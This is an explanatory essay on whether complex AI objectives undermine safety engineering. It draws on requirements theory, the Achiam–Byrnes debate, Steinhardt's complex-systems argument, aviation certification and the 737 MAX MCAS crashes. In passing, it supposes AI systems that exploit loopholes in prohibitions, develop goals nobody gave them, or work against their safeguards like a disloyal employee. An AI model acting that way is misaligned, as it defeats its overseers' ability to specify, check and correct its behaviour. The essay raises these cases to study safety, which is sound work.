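# Does complexity in AI objectives and outcomes make safety engineering harder?

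## The argument, the reply, and what safety engineering needs

Safety engineering means designing machines and industrial plants so that they seldom kill, injure or cause other serious damage. It began with bridges, boilers, railways and mines, and now covers airliners, nuclear reactors, medical devices and their software. Safety engineers work out in advance how a machine could do harm, decide what must be true for it to count as safe, build it from parts they understand, and collect evidence that it behaves as they intended.

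People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about how much of this carries over. The view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering has been gaining ground, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper that argues against it. One reason for doubt is complexity. Developers train or instruct an AI system to pursue something, its objective, which might be a score, a metric or a written instruction. What then happens in the world is the outcome, including effects that nobody measured. A long chain of causes connects the two, and some people believe the chain is too tangled for the engineer's methods. Their argument runs like this:

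1. Intricate relations link an AI system's objective to real outcomes, and they pass through users, institutions and other machines.
2. Nobody can write those relations down completely, so nobody can fully specify how the system ought to behave.
3. Engineers cannot verify or test behaviour that they have not specified.
4. So safety engineering is less reliable for AI systems than for the machines on which engineers developed it.

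The usual reply is that some machines are both intricate and safe. An airliner has more parts than any one engineer can keep in mind and flies through weather nobody controls, yet very few passengers die. Engineers achieved this through extensive testing and modular design, in which parts have defined interfaces so that people can understand, test and change each one separately. Intricacy alone therefore doesn't defeat safety engineering, and anyone who accepts the argument must explain what AI systems have that airliners lack. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that safety methods lose some reliability, and they can still be well worth using.

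### The engineering routine

Engineers follow much the same sequence of steps in every industry, whether they build flight controls or reactor shutdown systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes these steps for readers who work on AI.

Safety engineering starts by identifying hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. In one common technique, engineers consider what would happen if each of the machine's outputs were late, wrong or missing. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, they may have to add "is a lie" and "is offensive" to that list. Engineers then change the design to remove each hazard or reduce its effects. To prevent a fire, for example, they might remove the fuel and the sources of ignition. If they can't, they add a suppression system, and because that system can also fail, they add its failure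 to the list of hazards.

After some rounds of this, the engineers have requirements, which state what must be true in the world for the system to count as safe. Requirements rest on assumptions about the machine's surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider these assumptions often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job. From the requirements, the engineers derive a specification, which states how the machine itself must behave. They also settle the architecture, which determines what parts exist, how they connect, and where faults must be contained. Modular design is useful at this stage. The aim is to make safety depend on a few critical parts and to keep those parts simple enough to examine closely.

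Engineers then verify the machine against its specification and validate the specification against the real need. Bloomfield and Rushby add a check they call innocuity, which requires that anything in the machine beyond its requirements do no harm. Their example is a software library that engineers install whole to use a few trigonometric functions. This check looks far harder for a large language model. A bank that installs one to answer questions about mortgages also gets its ability to write poems and malware, which no requirement called for.

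The engineers gather the results into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of the most capable AI systems have adopted assurance cases, often to address catastrophic risks, and call them by their older name, safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines these developers' safety cases from the standpoint of the industries that used them first.

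Safety work continues once the machine is in service. Investigating incidents and near misses is a core task of reliability engineering, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, explains in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes an aircraft fleet considerably safer over the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

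Testing can't be the main source of confidence in very dangerous machines, because it would take too long. Suppose a machine has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody has any other information about it. If every constant failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the machine will run a further *m* hours without failing is *n*/(*n* + *m*). When *m* = *n*, the chance is one half, which is Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb. In aviation, catastrophic failures are supposed to be rarer than about one in a billion hours. A test of a billion hours would take around 115,000 years with one machine, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

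Engineers can avoid this problem if they have "any other information" about the system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who have examined a design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults can draw about ten times as much confidence from the same test. Ten thousand hours without a failure then support confidence in the next hundred thousand. That may be enough for the first year of a small fleet, and a first year without failures supports confidence in the second.

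Machine learning supplies little of this other information. A neural network's behaviour comes from a training procedure that adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the outputs score well, not from code that developers write line by line. The finished weights come with no explanation of how they produce that behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers cannot at present count on AI components to be free of faults, and should surround them with simpler, conventionally built guards that catch errors before they do damage. This is a serious answer to the four-step argument, because it lets engineers use a component they do not understand. But, as Bloomfield and Rushby state, a guard can catch an error only if someone has defined what counts as one.

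### World, specification, requirement

Defining what counts as an error is the subject of Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997), a paper from software engineering. Its central distinction fits in one line:

W, S ⊢ R

W is what is true of the world whatever the machine does. S is the specification, a description of how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world. R is the requirement, the thing people want to be true. The symbol in the middle means that R follows from W and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson wrote E, for environment, where W stands here.)

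The customer for a lift wants the car to stop at the right floor. The controlling computer can only switch a motor and read sensors, so where the car stops also depends on how the equipment behaves. In Jackson's example, the sensor at each floor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the computer cuts the motor when the sensor turns on, the car will therefore stop within a quarter of an inch of the floor. Engineers can know this without testing it, provided the facts about the equipment are right.

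A thermostat is just as tractable. Let R be that the room stays between 19 and 21 °C all winter. Let S be that the thermostat turns the boiler on when its reading falls to 19.5 and off when the reading rises to 20.5. W might then contain these statements:

- The sensor reads within 0.3 degrees of the true air temperature.
- After each switch the room drifts at most another 0.2 degrees before it turns round.
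- The house loses 0.25 kilowatts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and the boiler supplies 8 kilowatts.
- The outdoor temperature stays between −10 and 18 °C.

When the boiler turns off, the true temperature is at most 20.8 degrees, and the drift takes it to 21.0. The same calculation at the lower end gives 19.0. The boiler can hold a difference of 8/0.25 = 32 degrees. It can therefore keep the room at 20 until the outdoor temperature reaches −12, which is colder than W allows, so R follows.

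W can still cause trouble. Strong sunshine, ten guests or an open window will push the room out of its temperature band even when the thermostat meets its specification. R is also slightly off, because 19 to 21 °C is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the comfort people want. But the people in the room notice either problem within the hour and turn the dial.

For an AI assistant that answers the public's questions about health, a first attempt at R might be that its users make better decisions about their health and that it harms nobody. Jackson warned that even "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and that any general statement about the world may face an unlimited number of exceptions. "Better" and "harm" are even harder to define. For example, the same blunt answer can send one reader to the doctor in time and frighten another into staying at home.

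W has to describe how people read the answers, what they leave out of their questions, how much they trust a machine and what they do next. It also has to describe the world as it will be once the assistant is in use. Jackson makes this point about every new system and says that human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict. For example, if patients stop phoning a nurse because the assistant replies faster, a statement in W that was true during design becomes false.

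The specification S may mention only what crosses the boundary between machine and world, which for this assistant is text. Jackson wants a specification to reduce to rules of the form "whenever *c* is true, do *e* within a set time" or "whenever *c* is true, do not permit *e*", where the record of past events at the boundary determines whether *c* is true. "Never suggest a dose that would poison this reader" is not such a rule, because the text may not reveal the reader's weight, kidney function or honesty. Jackson gives a similar example in which a customer wants a lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program can meet this requirement.

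Even a perfect S would leave another gap, between S and the assistant's behaviour. A programmer can refine a specification step by step into code, but the assistant's developers train it with examples and a reward signal, which is a score used to make some outputs more likely than others. They then check how closely its behaviour fits S.

R can also be made wider or narrower, and the choice matters a great deal. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. They ask whether the requirement is about the turnstile, about admitting visitors, or about the zoo's profits, in which case the developers might properly advise selling the land. They decide the scope by writing a list of the events that the requirement may mention. One of their requirements is that anyone who has paid can enter. No machine can guarantee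 this if it is taken strictly, because a queue or a police cordon might be in the way, so they narrow it to require only that the machine itself not prevent entry.

Developers can similarly narrow the requirements on an AI assistant, for example to "never print a private person's home address when asked for it". Each narrowing brings the requirement closer to a checkable rule but leaves some possible harm uncovered. The premise that nobody can fully specify the right behaviour is therefore true of wide requirements but often false of narrow ones, and the strength of the argument depends on how much harm the narrow ones leave out.

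### Three meanings of complexity

People on both sides of the dispute use "complexity" for different properties, and a machine can have any one of them without the others.

A machine with many parts is merely complicated if engineers can work out its overall behaviour by understanding the parts, and modular design is the remedy.

A system's parts may interact so strongly that nobody could predict how the whole will behave. Engineers reserve the word "complex" for such systems. The IET, a British engineering institution, explains in *Read our new engineering safety factfiles* (2022) that complexity depends on the nature of the interactions, not on the system's size or number of elements. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent failures to unforeseen interactions among components that were each working correctly, a pattern the sociologist Charles Perrow named the "normal accident".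 Because of such interactions, *Engineering a Safer World*, the text of a 2026 conference talk on losing control of AI, treats safety as a property of the whole system. Dividing such a system into modules helps only if the interactions do not cut across the modules.

The remaining meaning concerns the requirement, R, rather than how a machine is built. A door lock has hardly any moving parts, yet no engineer can turn the requirement "Admit everyone who means no harm, and nobody else" into a rule about keys and bolts, and using better or fewer parts would not help.

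The four-step argument rests mainly on objectives being hard to state, and partly on strong interaction, while the airliner reply is mainly about the number of parts. The reply refutes the claim that size alone defeats engineers. But an airliner's main safety requirements, such as staying in the air and not catching fire, are fairly easy to write down, so airliners are weak evidence about machines whose requirements are hard to write down.

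### Achiam, Byrnes and the long specification

Joshua Achiam has made the best-known case for using ordinary engineering practice in AI safety. He was OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment before he became its Chief Futurist in 2026, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*. In March 2021 Achiam wrote that if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there". Developers would have to identify hazards, rank them and present the analysis so that others could follow it. Many people who worry about human extinction from AI rejected those practices wholesale, and Achiam called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such a clever group had ever made. In 2022 he asked for an actual specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out particular behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

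Achiam gave his reasons most clearly in posts from April 2023, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. He argued that there is market demand for handing complex decisions to AI systems with little human oversight, so a safety plan that depends on AI never holding power is useless. He thought people should study the decisions these systems will actually make, including how to keep an AI's financial decisions from risking enormous losses and how to cap the resources it can use for its own retraining. In each domain, developers would build datasets and models of the process, and turn constraints on outcomes into training objectives. In Jackson's terms, Achiam proposes to narrow R one domain at a time, learn the W of that domain, and write S. Mowshowitz replied that ordinary safety practice is necessary but very unlikely to be sufficient, though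 it might reveal a problem serious enough to make a developer stop.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), answered Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He disclaims real expertise, but he had seen the work up close. His list of what such engineers do starts with understanding exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about. For example, a sensor at his firm had to deliver a certain measurement at a set interval of milliseconds, within specified limits of noise and drift, in a specified environment.

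Byrnes then imagines an AGI whose owner wants it to found and run a hugely profitable company, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody knows what this AGI should be doing on a given Tuesday, and Byrnes thinks that is exactly why it is so valuable. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, even in a document of several hundred pages, because nobody had yet thought of one.

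Byrnes holds that high-reliability engineering is the right model for AI. The spacecraft instrument had to work the first time it reached the sun's atmosphere, and it did, because its builders understood it deeply and had checked that understanding against many partial tests. AGIs that spread through the world and invent new technologies will also face conditions that no safe test reproduced, and some of their mistakes may be permanent. Engineers call this difference between test conditions and real use a distribution shift. Byrnes gives the example of a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but fails at speed in cold rain. Only deep understanding lets anyone extrapolate from the track to the road, so the engineer's rigour is the bare minimum for AGI, even though nobody knows how to supply it. Byrnes guesses that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motivation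 or disposition, but he admits he does not know what that would look like.

One way around his argument is to specify only what the AGI must not do. Byrnes answers that an AGI trained to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, and that if it is trained to obey the spirit, a long list adds nothing to "don't do bad things". But detailed clauses and worked cases can show a learner what the spirit is, and they give testers something definite to check. One commenter on the essay said that safety work on systems like ChatGPT already consists largely of writing a long and growing specification of how the model should respond. Another thought that today's models are fairly easy to align this way. These comments are evidence for Achiam's method in jobs similar to the one developers tested, but not in the cold rain case.

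As an alternative, Anton Troynikov proposed limiting the computing power, electricity and other measurable resources an AGI uses. Engineers can set these limits even if they cannot predict what the AGI will do. Such a limit makes an excellent S because meters can check it. It falls short on R because a cap on electricity limits how much an AGI can do but gives little indication of whether what it does within the cap is harmful.

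The disagreement between Achiam and Byrnes depends largely on how broad the AI's task is. For a bounded task in a known environment, Achiam's programme looks like ordinary good engineering, and Byrnes gives no reason why it should fail. But engineers following the programme would have nothing definite to specify for an open-ended task. Achiam's own forecast weakens his case, because he expects the market to keep handing over more complex decisions with less oversight, which is a move from bounded tasks towards open-ended ones.

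### Are neural networks complex adaptive systems?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, raised an objection in 2023 that concerns the machine rather than the task, which was Byrnes's focus. He argued that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting components that adapt to their surroundings and change together over time. Ecosystems, financial markets and cities are other examples, and simple attempts to control them often go wrong. For example, a city may widen its highways to relieve congestion, only for the new lanes to attract more drivers and make the jams worse.

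Steinhardt attributes the difficulty to emergence, where the behaviour of the whole cannot easily be reduced to that of its parts, and to feedback loops, in which the parts keep influencing one another. Both make standard engineering tools much less effective. Boundaries between modules weaken, as when the branches of the United States government, designed to be separate, found ways to extend their power into one another's domains. Redundancy, the duplication of a part so that one failure does no harm, makes aircraft safer, but neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes them harder to analyse and correct. Steinhardt also expects such systems to develop goals that nobody gave them. His suggestions include training models to pursue limited aims, avoiding runaway feedback, and leaving some systems unbuilt.

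He qualifies some of this himself. Artificial neurons are not adaptive agents in the way drivers and firms are, and he wrote in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals, the worst features of complex systems, were not yet commonplace in neural networks. His case is strongest for the larger system that contains the network, where users, developers and other software adapt to what the model produces.

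Critics replied that the thesis is partly circular. If "complex" just means "hard to understand and control", then the claim that complex systems are hard to control is true by definition. Steinhardt avoids this problem by defining complexity in terms of interacting and adapting parts, but only if someone can check for those properties without first seeing whether control failed. The critics also pointed out that most of his examples show a single attempt at control. A city that widens a road and gets more traffic can learn from that and try a toll next. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer through this kind of feedback. The objection is good wherever early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. Evidence that separation of powers partly failed also has to be compared with how governments that never had it performed.

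Another objection accepts that AI is hard to make safe but denies that complexity is the reason. An airliner has a huge number of parts that engineers understand, whereas an AI product may be one opaque neural network with some fairly simple software around it. On this view, the difficulty comes from that opacity and from the chance that users or the AI itself will work against the safeguards, and the closest professional model is the precautions an organisation takes against a disloyal employee. Opponents reply that some dimensions along which an AI can fail, such as the stability of its goals, seem far more complicated than anything in an aircraft part. Both descriptions can be right, since a system can look simple from outside and be tangled inside, but they call for different remedies. Better tools for reading neural networks would reduce opacity and might show whether the networks are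 as tangled as Steinhardt fears, but they would not help anyone decide what to write for R.

Whether safety engineering can work for a given system then depends on four questions, and the answers may differ for an airliner, a taxi and a chatbot.

1. Can people state the wanted outcome, in terms definite enough that two observers would agree on whether it had happened?
2. Does understanding the parts predict the whole? If it does, modular design works and a modest amount of testing goes a long way.
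3. Do the tests resemble real use, including the ways in which people change their behaviour once the system is there?
4. Can people survive the failures and correct them? Trial and error has rescued many badly understood machines, but only where someone noticed the error and there was time for another trial.

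## Jet airliners: how a machine of many parts is made safe, and how one design failed

Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Eight of the accidents were fatal, killing 394 people on board. Two crashes, of an Air India flight and a PSA Airlines flight, account for over three quarters of the deaths, so one year's death toll is a poor measure of safety. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. At the recent rate, someone who took one flight every day would, on average, fly for about 15,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

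### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. It requires such failures to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on meeting this rule, defines this as not expected to happen even once during the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

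Bloomfield and Rushby quantify this. The aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights before the last one retires, averaging about 90 minutes each. The most heavily used types therefore fly for around 1.5 billion hours, so a failure that nobody expects in that time has to be rarer than about one in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This threshold matches the goal only loosely, because a failure with exactly that rate has a 14% chance of happening at least once to a type that flies 150 million hours, and a 78% chance for one that flies 1.5 billion.

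According to the FAA guidance, regulators first reached the one-in-a-billion figure differently. In the 1960s the British authority responsible for Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours, and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. Systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours.

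The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. If flights average 90 minutes, IATA's five-year figure works out to roughly one fatal accident per 8.4 million flight hours. Fatal accidents from all causes, including weather and human error, are now almost as rare as the British hoped fatal accidents from system failures alone would be.

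Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or significantly more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
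| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

Engineers assign these classes early in a design, and the class determines how much analysis each system gets. If they rate a failure too low, everything that follows will be too lenient.

### No single failure

Engineers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. This is one reason why airliners have at least two engines and more than one hydraulic system. Failures with a shared cause count as one failure, so if the same leak could soak two pumps, engineers must assume that both can fail together. Analysts go through the aeroplane zone by zone, looking for equipment packed too closely together, and work out what a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning could damage at once.

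Analysts draw a fault tree to estimate how often several failures will coincide. They put the catastrophe at the top and work down to the combinations of failures that would cause it. If the failures in a combination are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities to get the probability of that combination. They then add the probabilities of the different combinations, because any one of them would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

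The FAA gives a worked example with flights of two and a half hours. One part fails at a rate of 4 per million hours, and the failure can go undetected for up to 1,000 hours. By the end of that time, the chance that the part has failed is 0.000004 × 1,000 = 0.004. A second part fails once in ten million hours, so its chance of failing on a given flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that both have failed is therefore 0.004 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the target.

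The FAA would still reject this design. On up to 4 flights in 1,000, the aeroplane would be one failure away from disaster without anyone knowing, and a separate rule sets the limit at 1 in 1,000. Checking the hidden part every 250 hours would solve the problem. The full example has seven combinations, which together would cause about 0.9 catastrophes per billion hours. That total is acceptable, but three of the seven break the rules on hidden failures. Regulators evidently don't trust the total on its own, and the FAA says that a good number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

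They have good reason for caution, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only when the failures are independent. If a shared cause disables both parts once in ten million hours, it alone produces the catastrophe a hundred times more often than allowed, even if the fault tree shows an acceptable rate.

Partitioning helps to keep failures independent. Engineers separate the critical parts from everything else so that a fault in one region cannot spread to another. Seat-back screens, for example, run a lot of software that nobody has to analyse in depth. Engineers need only show that the screens cannot harm passengers or the rest of the aeroplane, for instance by starting a fire or exposing someone to high voltage.

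A part can also be complex inside but simple in how it fails. The FAA's example is a system that warns of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aeroplane towards the ground. Its software may be complex, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter to the pilots: it can raise a false alarm, give misleading information or stop working. This is the best support for the claim that modular design makes complex machines manageable. The safety analysis has to cover the ways parts can affect the aeroplane, and these are far fewer than the parts themselves.

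Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. If a program contains a mistake, every copy contains it, so three identical computers can all be wrong at the same moment. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems because engineers cannot list every state such a system can be in. It instead asks manufacturers to control how they write and check the software. DO-178, the industry standard, has five levels of rigour, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The level describes how carefully a program was developed, not how often it fails.

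Engineers also get part of W, the description of the world, from the FAA. It publishes probabilities that manufacturers can use without further justification, such as 2.5 in ten million flights for a lavatory fire and 3 in 1,000 for a strong crosswind at take-off or landing. It lists no accepted figure for a few conditions, including air colder than −70 °C.

Pilots have no such entry because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a number on crew errors. If the signs of a failure are recognisable and the response isn't too much work, the analysis may assume the crew will carry it out, so the fault tree includes no chance that the pilot fails to respond.

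### What testing can add

Confirming the one-in-a-billion target by testing alone would mean testing an airliner for 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that even much weaker targets are hard to confirm this way. The tests must be a fair sample of real use, there must be a reliable way to judge whether each test succeeded, and no test can fail, since a failure makes the number of tests needed enormous.

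A short calculation lies behind the tenfold gain that engineers get from prior confidence in a design. With no other information, a machine that has run for *n* hours has a chance of *n*/(*n* + 10*n*), or about 9%, of running for ten times as long again without failing. Now suppose, as before, that engineers are 95% confident that the machine contains no faults. If it does contain some, it fails at an unknown rate λ. After *n* clean hours, the chance of *m* more is:

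(0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λ(*n* + *m*))) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λ*n*))

Since nobody knows λ, the method assumes the value that gives the worst answer, which is why it is called conservative Bayesian inference. A very high λ would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one would rarely cause a failure afterwards. The worst value lies between them, at about one failure in 4*n* hours when *m* is 10*n*. Even then, the chance of getting through the next 10*n* hours without a failure is about 96%.

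That is much higher than 9%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the engineers' 95% prior confidence. The same formula gives at least 95% without any test. Testing raises the figure only a little and cannot make up for unjustified prior confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the year-by-year use of this method bootstrapping. If 10,000 hours of testing support a first year of 100,000 hours and nothing fails, the manufacturer has 110,000 hours without a failure, enough to support another 1.1 million, and so on. After five steps, the evidence covers more than a billion hours. Real fleets grow much more slowly than tenfold a year, so the method allows faster growth than they need.

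Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, though he accepts it where engineers have justified confidence beforehand. First-year passengers also bear a higher risk per hour than later passengers, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider ethically acceptable because the early risk is still tolerable. The method also assumes that next year will resemble this one, but a software update or a new kind of route may make it different.

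Bootstrapping also needs someone to notice and report what goes wrong. Aviation does this better than most industries, but its reporting has gaps. IATA found that only 63% of the accident investigations that began between 2019 and 2023 led to a report completed as international rules require. In Africa, only 19% did.

### MCAS

The Independent reported that the 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner more than fifty years old, with bigger engines mounted further forward. During early design, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

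*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. The NTSB took part in the investigations of both crashes because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If an angle-of-attack sensor's reading was above a certain threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and could keep doing so.

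The aircraft had two such sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A fault tree multiplies the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together, but MCAS needed only one sensor to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 hours. A function that relies on one sensor will misfire at the same rate. If it misfired only when two independent sensors erred within the same hour, it would do so about once in ten billion hours.

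Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. It had designed the function for medium speeds, but in March 2016 it decided to use MCAS at low speeds too, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, concluded that Boeing raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees per activation. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after this change, and Boeing kept the existing rating.

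Boeing judged that if MCAS wrongly moved the stabiliser as far as it could, the crew would have more work or less control but would cope, so it rated the failure "major". The FAA allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and its ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply to such failures. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when Boeing designed the MAX, said that single failures should not prevent continued safe flight and landing, and Boeing's rating implied that this one would not.

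The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately, and would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models. It also tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would.

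But Boeing simulated the movement without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on its side of the cockpit, sets off warnings that the two sides disagree, and starts the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The simulator tests included none of these effects. According to the NTSB, neither the tests nor the written safety assessment considered how the combined alerts would affect a crew trying to decide which procedure to follow.

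### The flight that survived and the two that did not

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX with this fault from Denpasar to Jakarta. Engineers had just replaced the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, describes the flight. The stick shaker started just after take-off. The captain saw that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were working. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat then warned that the aircraft was diving.

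After MCAS had pushed the nose down three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided he was dealing with a runaway stabiliser and cut off power to the motor that moves it. When he restored the power a few minutes later, the nose-down movements began again, so he cut it off for the rest of the flight. The stick shaker rattled for about 96 minutes until they landed.

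The captain told an engineer about the faulty readings but did not mention the stick shaker or the cut-off switches. He also filed a safety report, which the airline's safety department acknowledged at about 8.30 the next morning, after the same aircraft had crashed.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta in the same plane with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes, and the crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

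Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms of a faulty sensor and instructing pilots to cut off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. With these instructions, the FAA in effect tried to make Boeing's assumption about pilots true.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, its left sensor began to read 59 degrees higher than its right one. The crew discussed the cut-off switches, and the flight recorder's data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already so badly out of trim that the pilots had to keep pulling hard to stay level, and cutting off the motor had also disabled the electric switches they would normally have used to correct this. Trimming by hand did not work either, according to the early Ethiopian findings that KNKT summarises. The recorder shows two brief electric corrections about half a minute before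 impact, suggesting that the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, and regulators grounded the MAX around the world within days.

Boeing said that the redesigned MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could overcome by pulling on the column. Boeing also revised its manuals and training.

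The FAA also issued new guidance in 2024, carrying out an instruction from Congress to have manufacturers document how quickly pilots respond to failures. Where a safety case relies on the crew, manufacturers should now check with pilots and human-behaviour specialists that the crew will recognise the problem. They should also consider what happens if the crew does nothing, though they still don't have to estimate how often that will happen.

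### Which of W, S and R was wrong?

The requirement, R, was that the aircraft stay under control and be able to land after any single failure. It was sound, and nobody had trouble stating it or agreeing on whether an aircraft had met it.

MCAS also followed its specification when it received a high reading and pushed the nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby list MCAS among the failures that come from interactions between working parts, though a faulty sensor triggered this one.

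The mistakes were in W, the assumptions about the world. Boeing assumed that the sensor's reading would track the true angle, or that the crew would notice the error and correct it at once. On flight 610 both assumptions were false. Even if R follows from W and S, the proof doesn't show that R holds when W is false. In an NTSB statement, chairman Robert Sumwalt described the problem as a gap between the assumptions used to certify the plane and what the crews experienced.

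Boeing nevertheless made its main repair in S. It could not build a sensor that never failed or make every pilot quick and calm, so it rewrote the specification to depend less on either. R now follows from the weaker assumption that two sensors will not be wrong in the same way at the same time, and a pilot strong enough to pull back is a further defence. In that sense the old S was also at fault, because it relied on more of W than necessary. Engineers can often change a specification to rely less on doubtful assumptions about the world, provided they know which assumptions are doubtful.

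This matters for the four-step argument because the assumption that failed was about people, and the W of an AI assistant that answers questions from the public is almost entirely about people. The W of an airliner is mostly about air, metal and electronics, and decades of flying have given engineers good figures for much of it. Aviation's methods are weakest on assumptions about people, even when those people are trained pilots with a written procedure to follow.

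### Complexity or commercial pressure?

Complexity was arguably to blame. One sensor supplied data to several systems, and when it failed, each of them raised its own alarm. Boeing examined the stabiliser hazard separately from the fault's other effects, but the danger came from their combination. The NTSB notes that multiple alarms are more likely when systems are closely connected, since every system that depends on a failed part may report its own problem.

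But engineers could have predicted these interactions with methods that already existed. An engineer who traced the effects of a false sensor reading through the aircraft would have found the stick shaker, the disagreeing instruments and the nose-down commands, and could have tested them all together in the simulator. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the standard rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have ruled out the design.

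Commercial pressure helps to explain why Boeing missed several chances to find or reduce the danger. An airline that already flies the 737 saves money if its pilots need little retraining for the new version, so a manufacturer has reason to present a new function as a small change. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX has sections headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS" and "Boeing Rejected the Idea of an MCAS Indicator Light", and others on conflicts of interest and the FAA's bias in Boeing's favour. AirInsight points out that MCAS was not in the pilots' manuals. An indicator light, a page in the manual or an hour in a simulator would each have made the assumption about pilots a little more likely to be true. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times that the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing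 had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch it.

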